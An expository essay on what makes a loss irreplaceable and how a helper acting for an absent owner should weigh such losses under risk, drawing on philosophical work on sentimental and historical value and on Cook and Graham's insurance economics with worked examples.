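# Irreplaceable losses: how an agent should weigh them when judging the risk of an action

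## What makes a loss irreplaceable?

A loss is irreplaceable when the person who valued the lost thing would accept nothing available, at any price, as its equivalent. Economists use this idea to work out how much insurance a sensible person would buy on a pet or on her own health, environmental lawyers use it when a dam threatens a valley, and philosophers ask why nobody would swap a friend for an exact duplicate. People usually judge a risky action by multiplying the chance of a loss by its size, which they usually take from a price. This causes difficulty in all three fields because some things have no price, and others have one that bears little relation to what their owner would suffer by losing them.

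Suppose a helper is clearing a flat for its owner, who has moved abroad and does not answer the phone that afternoon. The helper has to decide how careful to be with each of four things: an electric kettle, a silver coin of a scarce date that dealers trade a few times a year at about $1,000, a bundle of letters from the owner's late mother, and an unlabelled cardboard box that is taped shut. None of the criteria of rarity, cost and permanence correctly identifies which things need care, though each seems like a reason for it.

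### Rare, costly, irreversible

A thing is rare when few of its kind exist. The coin is rare, but if the helper loses it, the owner can buy another of the same date and condition from a dealer, and most collectors would be content with that. Rarity mainly affects the price, sometimes enormously. Bradford's *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons* mentions a unique stamp that sells for millions of dollars. Even uniqueness is not enough to make a thing irreplaceable. The ordinary, dirty penny in your pocket is unique, as Bradford (2024) points out in *Irreplaceable Value*, because no other penny has exactly the same dings, scratches and dirt.

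The letters are the opposite case. Letters from parents are common. Martin (1979) observes in *The Concept of the Irreplaceable* that calling a thing unique always leaves something out, because a thing is unique in some particular respect. Whether these letters are unique depends on that respect, since there are millions of other old handwritten papers but these are the only letters this mother wrote to this daughter.

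Price doesn't determine whether a loss is irreplaceable. A shop can replace a cheap kettle, and a dealer can replace an expensive coin. Personal letters can be irreplaceable even if a buyer would pay almost nothing for them.

Irreversibility is harder to use as a test, because in one sense every loss is irreversible. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that an afternoon spent playing tennis can never be spent working instead, and that a destroyed refrigerator stays destroyed. A more useful notion considers what it would cost to reverse an effect. Some effects can be undone at little cost, some only at ruinous cost, and some not at all. Even then, permanence alone doesn't justify special precautions, and nobody takes them against losing a wisdom tooth. In the flat, once the rubbish lorry has crushed its load, the kettle and the letters are both gone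 for good, so the helper can't use finality to decide which of the two to be careful with.

A loss can be irreversible without being irreplaceable. No one can restore a burned banknote, but another note of the same value leaves its owner no worse off. Radin (1982), in *Property and Personhood*, calls money the archetype of property that people hold purely as a means, since "one dollar bill is as good as another." But the note might be the first dollar its owner ever earned. Martin imagines a prankster who finds such a dollar among a friend's possessions and thinks of swapping it for one from his own wallet. Martin thinks the swap would be wrong even though the friend would never detect it. Even if Martin is mistaken, the friend would refuse the trade if asked. The keepsake is irreplaceable and an ordinary dollar is not, even though burning either is the same physical act and equally irreversible.

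An action can also be reversible even though the thing lost is irreplaceable. If the helper gives the letters to a charity shop, the owner may be able to get them back the next morning, so the act is reversible for a day or so. The legal term "irreparable" covers both ideas. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2017) defines a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state of affairs, or if something can be done but it is not enough. The first condition is about what is possible, while the second also depends on whether the person who suffered the loss finds the remedy adequate.

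### Could replace it, and would

The most exact definition comes from economics. *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) defines two things as equivalent for a person if she is indifferent between any two collections of goods that differ only in which of those things they contain. Every snowflake, sugar crystal and Chevrolet is physically unique, but differences she considers unimportant do not affect her choices. A thing is replaceable only if its owner both could and would replace it after being fully compensated for its loss.

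Under Cook and Graham's definition, a possession can be irreplaceable even if its owner could replace it, because the definition depends on whether she would. They describe a woman who inherits a diamond brooch. She could sell it for $200, and a brooch that she regards as equivalent retails at $500. The brooch is most likely worth something between these figures to her, since she would sell it if it were worth less than $200 and could buy the equivalent for $500. If it is worth $350 to her, and an insurer pays her $500 after a thief takes it, she will keep the money, which is worth $150 more to her than the brooch was. The brooch is therefore irreplaceable by their definition.

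Cook and Graham's definition counts something on sale in a shop as irreplaceable, which is odd but suits their purpose. Their theory of insurance depends on separating goods whose value to the owner is fixed by a market price from goods whose value depends on her tastes and may change with her wealth. For someone deciding what not to throw away, the definition is too wide. Losing the brooch costs at most $500, and the kettle's value to its owner lies between a resale price and a replacement price that are both low. The letters would sell for roughly nothing, but no price caps their value to the owner, since no shop sells anything she would regard as equivalent. The lack of a cap makes them dangerous to handle, and the word "irreplaceable" is best kept for things like this. Cook and Graham themselves suspect that the most interesting applications of their theory are to such goods, whose value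 rests largely on sentiment.

Mortimer's *On Commodifying What Is Irreplaceable* uses an even narrower definition, reserving the term for what a person will not exchange even in principle. Some married couples would sell their wedding rings for a very large sum, while others would find the suggestion horrifying. On Mortimer's account, only the second group value the rings as irreplaceable. This seems to confuse whether a person will bargain with whether she thinks an equivalent exists. The owner of the flat might give up her mother's letters if that were the only way to save her house, but she would hardly think she had received their equivalent.

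Whether money can compensate her depends on what compensation means. Economists describe a person's preferences with a number called utility, which is higher for any situation she prefers and need not measure pleasure. In Cook and Graham's treatment, utility depends on how much wealth she has and on whether she still has the thing in question, and full compensation is the smallest payment that restores her utility to its level before the loss. The philosophical paper *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* uses a stricter definition, in which compensation cancels a loss by making us as well off as before "in all relevant respects". A second copy of a lost book often does this, but nothing does it for someone grieving over a death. Money that saves the house may compensate the owner in the economist's sense but not in the philosopher's, because she is as well off on the whole but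 still has no letters. Some of the disagreement over whether money can "make up for" such losses comes only from this difference in definition.

An irreplaceable thing does not necessarily outrank everything else. People will pay only a certain amount to protect an endangered species, and Sunstein remarks that a good can lack substitutes without being infinitely valuable. Bradford imagines a demon who threatens to destroy a mediocre but irreplaceable painting unless you live on thin gruel for the rest of your life. You may let the demon destroy it. Likewise, the helper has no duty to spend a month reading every scrap of paper in the flat.

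### Whose loss, and how many copies

If a substitute is whatever the owner would accept as one, the same object can be replaceable for one person and irreplaceable for another. Radin's example is a stolen wedding ring. Insurance money makes up for the loss if the ring was stolen from a jeweller, but if it was stolen from a loving wearer, the price of a new ring does not, and perhaps no sum would. Radin proposes to gauge how closely an object is bound up with a person by the pain of losing it, particularly by whether a replacement relieves that pain.

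In May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up two caves in Juukan Gorge, Western Australia, while exploring for iron ore. The Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people held the caves sacred, and they and their ancestors had occupied them for at least 46,000 years. As Mortimer tells it, the company knew what the caves meant to them, had the legal right to proceed, and expected to extract minerals worth 135 million Australian dollars. For Rio Tinto the site was one source of ore among others. An estimate made only from the company's point of view could get every figure right and still leave out what the company's critics most objected to.

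The helper in the flat is in a similar position, since the letters mean nothing to her. Bradford distinguishes personal irreplaceable value from the impersonal kind, which gives everyone a reason to protect a thing, such as the Sistine Chapel. A four-year-old's drawing on the refrigerator door has personal value. It gives her parent a reason to keep it, and if it gives a visitor any reason, that reason is for the parent's sake. The helper's reason to be careful with the letters is likewise for the sake of the person who values them. She cannot discover it from her own feelings about the letters or from their price.

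If nobody values a thing, nobody needs a substitute for it. Martin says smallpox was no doubt irreplaceable in some sense, yet its eradication was a great good. On his analysis, a thing is irreplaceable if it is necessarily the only member of some kind, but this is a reason to keep it only if there ought to be something of that kind. That condition is met for the mother's letters, at least as long as the daughter cares about them, but not for smallpox.

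Irreplaceability comes in degrees, because it also depends on what else exists. About 650 Stradivarius violins survive. Bradford suggests that a person might reasonably take a bullet for the last one, though hardly for one of several, yet the last violin need not be any finer than it was before the others were lost. Its quality is separate from what Bradford calls its degree of irreplaceable value, which grows as the number of such objects, *n*, falls, roughly along the curve 1/*n*. Going from 650 violins to 649 raises the degree by less than 0.2%, while going from two to one doubles it. The curve is an illustration that no one has measured, but its shape is plausible, and it applies to ordinary possessions too. If the taped box holds family photographs and the owner's brother has a print of each, throwing it out is a mistake that can be fixed with an apology and new copies. If his prints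 burned in a fire last year, that fire made the box more precious.

New substitutes can also appear. Martin notes that rubber trees and natural diamonds mattered more to industry before chemists produced synthetic versions. In *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, Matthes denies that historical value always makes an object irreplaceable. It is harder to decide whether a copy is an acceptable substitute than to count the copies, and an owner may reject a copy that she cannot tell from the original.

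### Expected loss

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the standard technical measure of risk is an expectation value, which is the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of its severity. For accidents, severity is often the number of deaths, but other measures of severity give other measures of risk. When severity is measured in money, the product is the expected loss.

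Suppose the helper could save a quarter of an hour, worth perhaps $5, by throwing out the taped box unopened. She guesses that there is one chance in fifty that it contains a second coin like the one in the drawer, worth $1,000, and that otherwise it contains old cables. The expected loss is 0.02 × $1,000, or $20, which is more than the $5 she would save, so she should open the box. Now suppose the one chance in fifty is that it contains the only photographs of the owner's childhood. A market stall might give $1 for them, which makes the expected loss two cents, so she would throw the box out. But if the owner would have paid $2,000 to keep the photographs, the expected loss should have been 0.02 × $2,000, or $40, twice what it was for the coin. The two-cent estimate left out $1,999 of the possible loss because the market price didn't include what the photographs were worth to the owner.

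Anyone who acts under risk therefore faces three problems. The first is recognizing that a loss would be irreplaceable. The photographs were inside a box, and even in plain view they might have looked like waste paper, because what made them irreplaceable was a fact about their owner. The second is deciding how much weight to give the loss. The $2,000 figure was made up, and it is far from obvious what figure to use when the owner would accept no substitute, or how much a one-in-fifty chance of such a loss should count. The third is the error that results when an estimate ignores irreplaceability. These errors may not cancel out. Leaving aside the trouble of selling, a thing is worth at least its sale price to an owner who chooses to keep it, so an estimate based on sale prices can understate her loss but not overstate it. A helper who relies on such estimates will throw out too many boxes.

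## Why does an equally good copy sometimes fail to make up for a loss?

A copy can match the original in every feature anyone could inspect and still have a different past. If the owner valued the original for its past, perhaps because of who made it or gave it to her, the copy lacks what she valued. Most of the philosophers discussed below accept some version of this explanation. They disagree about whether anyone has good reason to care about a thing's past, how many other objects might share the part of the past that matters, and whether being irreplaceable makes a thing more valuable or only makes its loss harder to repair.

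These disagreements matter in practice when a person can save only some of what is at risk. Suppose a pipe bursts while the helper is in the flat, and she has time for one trip downstairs. She can carry either a mantel clock that stopped years ago and belonged to the owner's grandmother, or a crate holding a coffee machine, a food mixer and a radio. The water will ruin whatever she leaves. The clock would sell for $40, and the things in the crate would cost $600 to replace.

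### Missy and the duplicate friend

Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* begins with a $2.3 million research project in Texas to clone a dog called Missy. Her owners accepted that the clone would not be Missy, but hoped to go on loving in the new dog what they had loved in her. Some critics called them too sentimental about a pet, but Grau thinks they were not sentimental enough. If their love could pass so easily to another dog with the same shiny coat and playful temper, perhaps they had only ever loved those traits rather than Missy herself.

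A clone shares only its original's genes, so the family might have been disappointed for other reasons, such as a difference in upbringing. Grau's main thought experiment removes this complication. A close friend of yours moves permanently to a planet exactly like this one, where her life will go as well as it would have gone here. An exact physical and psychological duplicate, created just before the switch, takes over her job and other responsibilities. You will never hear from the original again. Nothing bad has happened to her, and the duplicate has every quality you liked in her, yet Grau expects most people to feel that they have lost something. To persuade doubters, he reverses the case: if you were the one leaving and your friend heard the news without concern, you would reasonably take it as an insult.

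Pascal argued that we never love a person, only qualities, because smallpox can destroy a woman's beauty, and a lover's love along with it, without destroying the woman. Grau replies that a person is a particular individual who has qualities, not a bundle of qualities or a featureless thing hidden behind them, and that we can be attached to the individual. This shows that the attachment is possible, but not that it is reasonable. Reasons normally generalise, so if a friend's sense of humour is a reason to love her, it is an equally good reason to love an exact duplicate of her. Grau concedes that such attachments may be partly unreasoned, but denies that they are irrational. On his account, the friend differs from the duplicate because of the history you share with her, which nobody else can have.

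The thought experiment depends on a reaction that Grau predicts but did not measure. Even if he is right about it, it shows only how people value their friends, not how they should. This is less of a problem for the helper than for a philosopher, because the helper is acting for someone else. If the owner would refuse an exact duplicate of the clock, the helper should not treat a duplicate as making up for the loss, even if the owner could not justify her refusal.

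Someone who refuses a replica may still accept a different substitute. Grau points out that people can refuse duplicates because of two different attachments. One admirer of Jimi Hendrix wants the guitar he played at Woodstock, while another would be happy with any guitar he played. Both would turn down a perfect replica, but only the first would turn down another of Hendrix's guitars. Similarly, a woman who owns her grandmother's clock might refuse any replica of it but be content with her grandmother's sewing box. If her aunt has the sewing box and would part with it, losing the clock would matter less than it first seemed.

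### Useless things worth keeping

Perhaps the owner values the clock only for what it does for her, such as bringing back memories or giving comfort. The clock would then have instrumental value, meaning value as a means to something else, and anything that did the same for her equally well would be as good.

G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its own inner nature, so exact duplicates must have the same intrinsic value. A clock that matters because it belonged to someone's grandmother could then be valuable only as a means. Christine Korsgaard argued that this view confuses two distinctions. The first is between valuing something as a means and valuing it for its own sake (final value), and the second is between value that comes from a thing's own features and value that comes from its relations to other things. If we separate them, the clock can be valuable for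 its own sake because of its relation to the grandmother.

In *Sentimental Value*, Fletcher (2009) defines a thing as having sentimental value if it is valuable for its own sake because someone owned, used or gave it within a relationship of family, friendship or romantic love, or because it played a part in a significant experience. Such value can outlast the feelings that created it. For example, a place can still matter to a former couple who have become indifferent to each other.

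Anthony Hatzimoysis worried that Korsgaard's scheme would leave out keepsakes such as broken ivory combs and sea pebbles, which have no use. Her examples were luxurious but useful things, like handsome china and enamelled frying pans, which people value for their own sake on condition that they work. Fletcher (2008), in *On Hatzimoysis on Sentimental Value*, answers that usefulness is only one of the relations on which final value might depend, and that having belonged to someone can be another. Hatzimoysis also preferred to call sentimental value "complete" instead of "final", because a pebble is neither the goal of any activity nor a basic ingredient of a good life. This second disagreement seems to be about wording, since both philosophers think that a useless object can be valuable for its own sake because of its past.

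Fletcher offers two main arguments against the view that keepsakes are only a means to pleasure. First, people refuse to swap a sentimental sweater for something that would give them slightly more pleasure, and their refusal seems reasonable. Second, someone who trades the sweater for a great deal of pleasure may be right to do so, but some regret still seems appropriate. If the sweater had been only a source of pleasure, she would have nothing to regret, because she would simply have exchanged less of a good for more of it. Fletcher adds that certain keepsakes, especially those of a dead spouse, make their owners unhappier on balance, and that the owners often know this and keep them anyway.

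The painful keepsakes are strong evidence against the simplest version of the instrumental view, on which pleasure is the only end, but weaker evidence against a broader version that allows other ends. In *On Sentimental Value*, on the Blog of the APA, Vu Ngoc suggests that sentimental objects help people understand themselves and remember what matters to them. If the clock serves several such ends, there may be no single substitute that serves them all, and the owner could regret losing it even though it was only a means. Fletcher admits that no argument conclusively refutes the instrumental view.

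Tucker makes the opposite challenge in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*, arguing that the stock examples of things with this sort of final value, such as Abraham Lincoln's pen and Princess Diana's dress, cannot have it. If Tucker is right, philosophers will have to classify keepsakes differently, but the owner's willingness to accept a substitute for the clock will not change. That willingness determines whether the clock is replaceable in the sense used here.

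An owner can also be attached to the wrong things. The Blog of the APA piece discusses Levi Tenen's proposal that a keepsake gives its owner a reason to value it for its own sake only if her love or admiration for the person it came from is warranted. Vu Ngoc objects with the case of Jeanne, who loves someone far too much, or loves someone wicked. Tenen's proposal implies that Jeanne's boxes of mementos have no sentimental value, however much they mean to her. The helper should not try to decide whether an attachment is warranted while water is coming through the ceiling. If the owner would grieve for the clock, that is reason enough to be careful with it.

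Fletcher thinks other people's sentimental value may require only that we respect it, which means we shouldn't damage the thing but needn't pay for its upkeep. He also thinks people would give up a keepsake for a large enough benefit. So on his view the helper should count the clock as worth more than its $40 sale price, but it may not outweigh the crate.

### Cohen's eraser

Grau and Fletcher say the clock matters because of its relation to particular people. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, goes further and defends a bias towards keeping existing valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. He distinguishes valuing a thing for its special relation to oneself from valuing it as the particular valuable thing it is. He adds, more briefly, that we must accept some things as given and not try to reshape everything.

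Cohen's example of personal valuing is an eraser that he kept throughout his academic career. Matthes reports that Cohen would have hated to lose it even if he could have replaced it with one of the same worn shape and dingy colour. His example of the other kind of valuing is a painting finished five minutes ago. It has almost no history and nobody is attached to it, but he thinks there is still a reason not to destroy it and use its pigment in a better painting. Other reasons can outweigh this one. Cohen allows that someone might think it was right to replace an old building with the greatest one ever built, and still be distraught that the old one is gone.

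Cohen rejects the view that only the amount of value matters. On that view, replacing a valuable thing with a more valuable one is always an improvement and leaves nothing to regret. Suppose a painting is worth 100 on some scale and its replacement would be worth 105. Someone who holds that view would replace the painting. Cohen may keep it and forgo the extra value, which is why he calls conservatism "an expensive taste". He might accept a replacement worth 200, but he gives no rule for how much extra value is enough.

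Matthes accepts that we value some things for what they are, but he has three objections to the idea that intrinsic value makes every particular thing that has it irreplaceable. First, it is unclear why the idea should apply only to things with *intrinsic* value. An umbrella is also a particular thing, and the only apparent reason to exclude it is that nobody feels umbrellas are irreplaceable, which is what the idea was supposed to explain. Second, the idea makes too many things irreplaceable. Wild flowers are as beautiful in themselves as many paintings, but if a child steals the ones you have just picked, you can pick another handful from the same field and be no worse off. Third, some irreplaceable things have no intrinsic value, such as an ugly bracelet from a friend. Cohen could count the bracelet as personal, like his eraser, but this would not explain the case of an ancient artefact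 that matters to people who have no connection with it.

A defender of maximising can also account for some of Cohen's cases. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) explains that she can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value. The old building would then be worth more than its architecture suggests, and keeping it might be the best option. This doesn't work for the five-minute-old painting, which has no history to count. That case depends on an intuition that many people may not share. Nebel takes the intuition seriously in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), but he still finds problems in two of the three explanations he considers for it.

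Cohen's case for personal valuing seems much stronger. By its reasoning, the helper shouldn't throw out the stopped clock and buy the owner a better one as a surprise. In the flood, the helper has a reason to save the clock rather than the crate, since the owner presumably has no special relation to her food mixer. But the argument doesn't establish how many food mixers the clock is worth.

### Two rings with one past

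Matthes argues that a thing's history does not explain why nothing can replace it, or does so only sometimes. Everything has its own history, including every umbrella, so if a distinct history were enough, everything would be irreplaceable. Under his stricter test, an object is meaningfully irreplaceable if and only if no plausible substitute would be valuable in the same *way* as the original.

The test concerns what kind of value a thing has, not how much. Two Andy Warhol prints from the same series may be valuable in exactly the same way. If so, either can replace the other, although burning one would still be very bad. The test also concerns what a person has reason to accept as a replacement, not only what she will accept. Matthes imagines a man who treats every object he has ever handled as a relic. He has noticed that the objects are all different and wrongly concluded that they are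 all valuable in different ways.

Suppose the owner treasures the clock because it belonged to her grandmother. A sewing box and a set of spoons also belonged to her grandmother, so none of these things is irreplaceable by Matthes's test, but all of them are still heirlooms. Matthes also imagines a world in which objects sometimes divide like cells. Your grandfather's ring becomes two rings, each with the original's whole past. You could have no reason to prefer one to the other, so neither is irreplaceable. Yet you would value each for its link to your grandfather, as you valued the single ring.

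A thing can also have no substitute and still be valued only for its use. If only one umbrella were left in the world and nobody could make another, people would still value it as a way of keeping dry. Nobody cherishes the only key to a lockbox, though it is irreplaceable in the same sense, but people can cherish a great-grandmother's key that no longer opens anything.

According to Matthes, we value historical things for their connection with the past. The desk at which Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence has such a connection, and no carpenter can build a desk today that was in that room in 1776. Things with such a connection therefore seem irreplaceable, but several things may share the same one. Windsor's *Keepsakes* gives a domestic example. A family has two old prints of a photograph of a grandfather, made at the same time and kept ever since in the same album. Nobody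 can *reproduce* the old prints, because a new print would have the same image but lack the family history, yet either old print can still *replace* the other.

The divided ring shows that a thing can matter for its history and still be replaceable. But heirlooms may not usually have substitutes, because even those from the same grandmother differ in ways that may matter. She may have wound the clock every night of the owner's childhood and never used the spoons. How closely a substitute's history must match depends on the owner, and the helper may have no way to ask.

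Matthes's test also needs care when several things are at risk together. If the helper checks both of Windsor's prints before discarding either, she will find that each has a duplicate, and she may throw both away. She has to check again after discarding the first, because the second is then the only one left.

Matthes argues in *Engaging with the Past* (2013) that our reasons to preserve things depend on our reasons to engage with them, so nobody would have a reason to preserve even the *Mona Lisa* if no one could ever engage with it. Windsor is less sure that this holds for keepsakes, because people store wedding dresses and childhood toys for decades and might be reluctant to throw them out even if they could never see them again. If Windsor is right, the clock having sat in a cupboard for years is weak evidence that its owner wouldn't miss it.

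### The last violin

Collectors and museums often act as if uniqueness made a thing better. Bradford's *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons* examines the thesis that uniqueness adds to intrinsic value. In the sense that concerns collectors, a thing is unique if it differs from the other members of its kind while they resemble one another. A toothbrush that a faulty machine has twisted into a corkscrew shape is unique in this sense but no better for it, so uniqueness could at most add value to something already good.

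Even this modest version of the thesis conflicts with a principle that most moral philosophers accept, that there is some reason to bring about more good. If being unique makes a violin better, there is some reason to make violins unique. We could do that by painting green and white stripes on a Stradivarius, or by destroying all the others. Suppose two are left, each worth 100, and being the only one adds 10. Burning one reduces the total from 200 to 110, so nobody should do it, but the extra 10 is still a slight reason to. Bradford thinks there is no reason to. If a defender of the thesis makes the bonus too small to notice, it can't explain why people would go to such lengths for the last Stradivarius, which was the reason for believing in the bonus.

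Bradford's solution is to distinguish the value of such a thing from the way it has that value. Bradford calls a property, such as having been painted by Michelangelo, unreinstantiable if nothing new can ever acquire it. A thing's value is irreplaceable when it depends on properties like these. Pleasure is replaceable, because someone who goes without dessert at lunch can make up for it at dinner. Nobody can make more Stradivarius violins, so the only way to promote their irreplaceable value is to keep the ones we have, and the reason to preserve them gives us no reason to burn any.

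Like Matthes, Bradford has to avoid the conclusion that everything is irreplaceable. *Irreplaceable Value* does this by asking which properties are central to explaining a thing's value. The dust in the clouds at sunset has a history that nothing else could share, but other dust would have made the sky just as beautiful. The patina on a 200-year-old chair is partly dirt, but if someone had put that dirt there last year, the chair would be a fake, so the dirt's history is central to explaining the chair's value.

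Matthes says that one of the Warhol prints can replace another. Bradford replies that this is true only within somebody's collection. If a fire destroys my print and I buy yours, my collection is whole again, but the world has one print fewer and nobody can make another Warhol. Each seems to be right about a different loss. A museum service responsible for a country's art should count what survives anywhere. The helper acts for one owner, and an heirloom from the aunt's house could make up for her loss, though the aunt would then be without it.

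Bradford's 1/*n* curve can also explain why the last violin is especially important without adding a bonus for uniqueness. Suppose the curve sets how much value each loss removes, so that losing one of two violins removes 50 and losing the last removes 100. Two violins are then worth 150 together, and one is worth 100. Since every loss makes things worse, nobody has a reason to destroy a violin, and there is more reason to guard the last one. Bradford does not put it this way, and keeps the curve separate from the amount of value. An agent would usually take the same precautions under either description. The two could lead to different choices in a trade, because Bradford thinks we may have reason to preserve an irreplaceable thing even when doing so somewhat reduces total value.

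### What a cheque can repair

A person who loses the crate and a person who loses the clock can both receive money, but the money serves a different purpose in each case. Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, says the moral function of compensation is to put right what would otherwise be wrongful injuries, and he distinguishes two kinds. Means-replacing compensation gives people equivalent means to the ends they already had. Ends-displacing compensation helps them pursue other ends, which may leave them as well off overall.

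With $600 the owner can replace the coffee machine, mixer and radio and carry on as before. If her grandmother's clock is gone, no sum will bring it back. She might spend the money on a holiday with her sister instead. That could compensate her fully in the economist's sense, leaving her no worse off overall. But she could still have a complaint, because whoever lost the clock forced her to change what she wanted.

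Even the second kind of compensation looks inadequate for some losses. In *The Irreplaceability of Place*, Madock (2021) considers people who lose their homeland. He finds that none of the proposals he examines fully meets the burden of reparation, suggests that the problem may be the concept of compensation itself, and looks to restorative justice instead. The loss of the clock is a smaller matter, and something other than money might partly remedy it. If the aunt hands over the sewing box, the owner again has something her grandmother used, which replaces the means to at least one of the owner's original ends.

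### A source of value, or an obstacle to repair?

On the whole, the arguments support the view that irreplaceability prevents a loss from being made good but is not itself a source of value. Having no equal doesn't make the last umbrella or the twisted toothbrush worth cherishing, and the divided ring keeps all its meaning when it gains an equal. A thing's value comes from its history, its quality or its relation to someone, and irreplaceability determines how much of that value is permanently lost with the thing. The main exception is an owner who cares about uniqueness itself, as someone might with a poem that a friend wrote for her and showed to nobody else. Even then, the uniqueness is part of what she values in the poem.

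If the helper saves the clock, the owner can replace everything in the crate for $600. If she saves the crate, the owner loses whatever the clock was worth to her, because the owner can't limit the loss by buying another. The helper should therefore save the clock if she thinks the owner would give up more than $600 to keep it. If her best guess is $550, she should save the crate. Adding another $100 because the clock is irreplaceable would be a mistake, since the $550 already includes everything the owner would miss. If irreplaceability were a separate source of value, adding the $100 would be correct and she should save the clock. Cohen and Bradford would allow some extra weight for preservation in a close case, but neither says how much or makes the weight infinite.

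The helper is more likely to err by valuing the clock at $40. She should leave the crate if her guess is anywhere above $600, and she might reasonably guess that high for a clock that someone has kept for years after it stopped. Calling the aunt could bring her guess back down.

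## How much should a small chance of an irreplaceable loss count?

In the flood, the water was certain to ruin whatever the helper left behind. More often she faces only a chance of loss, such as the one chance in fifty that the taped box holds the only photographs of the owner's childhood. It isn't obvious which sum of money she should multiply by that chance. She could use what the owner would pay to avoid losing the photographs, how much money would leave the owner as well off without them, or what the owner would pay for a small cut in the chance of losing them, divided by the size of the cut. For a kettle, all three are roughly its price. For something irreplaceable, they can differ widely, and there may be no sum large enough to compensate the owner.

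Cook and Graham worked out how these sums are related. Their theory also explains why a sensible person might choose not to insure the thing she treasures most but still pay a lot to keep it safe.

### With the letters and without them

Let K(W) be the owner's utility at wealth W if she keeps her mother's letters, and L(W) her utility at the same wealth if she loses them. She would rather have them, so L(W) is always below K(W). More money raises both, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. This makes her averse to financial risk, because losing $1,000 would lower her utility by more than winning $1,000 would raise it.

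Her ransom value, R, is the most she would pay to avoid a certain loss of the letters. Paying it leaves her exactly as well off as losing them would:

K(W − R) = L(W)

Her compensation value, C, is the least money that would leave her as well off after losing them:

L(W + C) = K(W)

She can't pay more than she has, so R can't exceed her wealth. C has no such limit, and it is infinite if no amount of money would make up for the loss.

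The two sums differ because receiving C makes her richer. She then has W + C, and at that wealth she would pay exactly C to get the letters back, so C is her ransom value at the higher wealth. If R grows with wealth, C is larger than R, and Cook and Graham call the thing "normal". If R shrinks as wealth grows, they call it "inferior". They thought most irreplaceable things were normal for most owners and could not think of a clear example of an inferior one. For a replaceable thing, wealth does not affect R, so R and C are equal.

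When her wealth rises by a dollar, R changes by

R′(W) = 1 − L′(W) / K′(W − R)

where L′ and K′ stand for the utility that one more dollar would add. To see what this means, compare an owner who has lost the letters and kept her money with one who has paid the ransom and kept the letters. They are equally well off. If an extra dollar would do more for the one who paid, R rises with wealth and the letters are normal.

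### Leaving treasures uninsured

Suppose an insurer offers the owner cover at a fair price, meaning the premium equals the average payout. If the chance of loss is 10%, $1,000 of cover costs $100. At a fair price, a risk-averse owner would insure a replaceable thing for its full value, but Cook and Graham show that she would buy less than full cover for a normal irreplaceable one.

Insurance leaves her with more money if she loses the letters and less if she keeps them. An extra dollar of cover is worth buying only if a dollar would do her more good after a loss than without one. She stops buying when L′(*x*) = K′(*y*), where *x* is her wealth after a loss and *y* is her wealth without one. Full cover would pay R(*x*), enough to make her indifferent to losing the letters. But if the letters are normal, then with that much cover a dollar would do her less good after a loss than without one.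 She therefore buys less than full cover, and would still be sorry to lose the letters.

How much insurance she buys depends on how losing the letters would change the usefulness of money to her. If she would want to spend more on visiting her mother's relatives once the letters were gone, some insurance makes sense. If money would be just as useful to her, she buys none. If the loss would spoil her enjoyment of what money buys, her best plan is to bet on *keeping* the letters, so that she has more money if they are safe and less if they are gone.

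If a death doesn't change how useful money is to a household, Cook and Graham expect the household to insure each member's life for that person's net financial contribution plus funeral costs. Its demand for insurance on a dependent child would then be negative. An annuity, which pays only while someone is alive, is a bet on that person's survival. They would also ordinarily expect a sports fan to bet against his own team, as insurance against defeat, unless the value he places on its winning rises steeply enough with his wealth, in which case he will bet on it.

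It is hard to know which pattern real losses follow. In *The design of an optimal insurance contract for irreplaceable commodities*, Huang and Tzeng (2006) allow for all of them and note that economists disagree even about how ill health affects the usefulness of money. In *Estimation of State-Dependent Utility Functions Using Survey Data*, Viscusi and Evans (1991) found that people treated all but one of the minor, temporary health effects in the study like a drop in income. A loss of that kind has the same ransom value at every level of wealth, so people should insure it fully, as they would a replaceable thing. The death of a child or the loss of a mother's letters may be different.

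### What a small cut in risk is worth

Insurance changes what happens after a loss, whereas a smoke alarm or a careful helper makes the loss less likely. The protection value, V, is what a small cut in the chance of loss is worth per unit of probability, so a cut of one percentage point is worth about 0.01 × V. If the owner already has as much fair insurance as she wants, Cook and Graham's formula is

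V = (*x* − *y*) + [K(*y*) − L(*x*)] / K′(*y*)

The first part is the insurance payout, *x* − *y*, which costs her less to buy now that she is less likely to need it. The second part is the harm that the insurance leaves uncovered, converted into money by dividing by K′(*y*), the utility of one more dollar. The second part is zero for a fully insured thing, so V equals the amount of insurance. It is positive for a normal irreplaceable thing, so the amount of insurance understates what protection is worth.

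One of Cook and Graham's examples uses natural logarithms. Suppose the owner has $100,000, K(W) = ln(W) and L(W) = ln(0.8W), so losing the letters hurts as much as losing a fifth of her wealth. R is then $20,000. C is $25,000, because 80% of $125,000 is $100,000. An extra dollar adds 1/W to her utility whether or not she has the letters, so she buys no insurance and *x* and *y* are both $100,000. The formula reduces to V = W × ln(1/0.8), which is about $22,314, so a one-percentage-point cut in the risk is worth about $223 to her. If losing the letters hurt as much as losing four-fifths of her wealth, L(W) would be ln(0.2W). R, C, V and the value of the risk cut would all rise, but she would still buy no insurance.

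| | L(W) = ln(0.8W) | L(W) = ln(0.2W) |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance bought | $0 | $0 |
| Ransom value, R | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Protection value, V | $22,314 | $160,944 |
| Compensation value, C | $25,000 | $400,000 |
| One-point cut in risk (0.01 × V) | $223 | $1,609 |

In both columns the insurance bought is less than R, R is less than V, and V is less than C. Cook and Graham prove that this order holds for every normal irreplaceable thing if the owner is risk-averse and can buy fair insurance.

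The reason is easiest to see in the first column. Suppose the owner starts out certain to lose the letters and buys safety one percentage point at a time. Each point is worth about 0.223% of her current wealth, so the first costs her $223 and later ones cost less because she is getting poorer. After a hundred payments the letters are safe and she has spent $20,000, which is R. Now suppose the letters start out safe and she accepts the risk one point at a time in return for money. Each payment has to be larger than the last because she is getting richer, and the total comes to $25,000, which is C. V is a hundred times what a point is worth at her starting wealth, so it falls between R and C.

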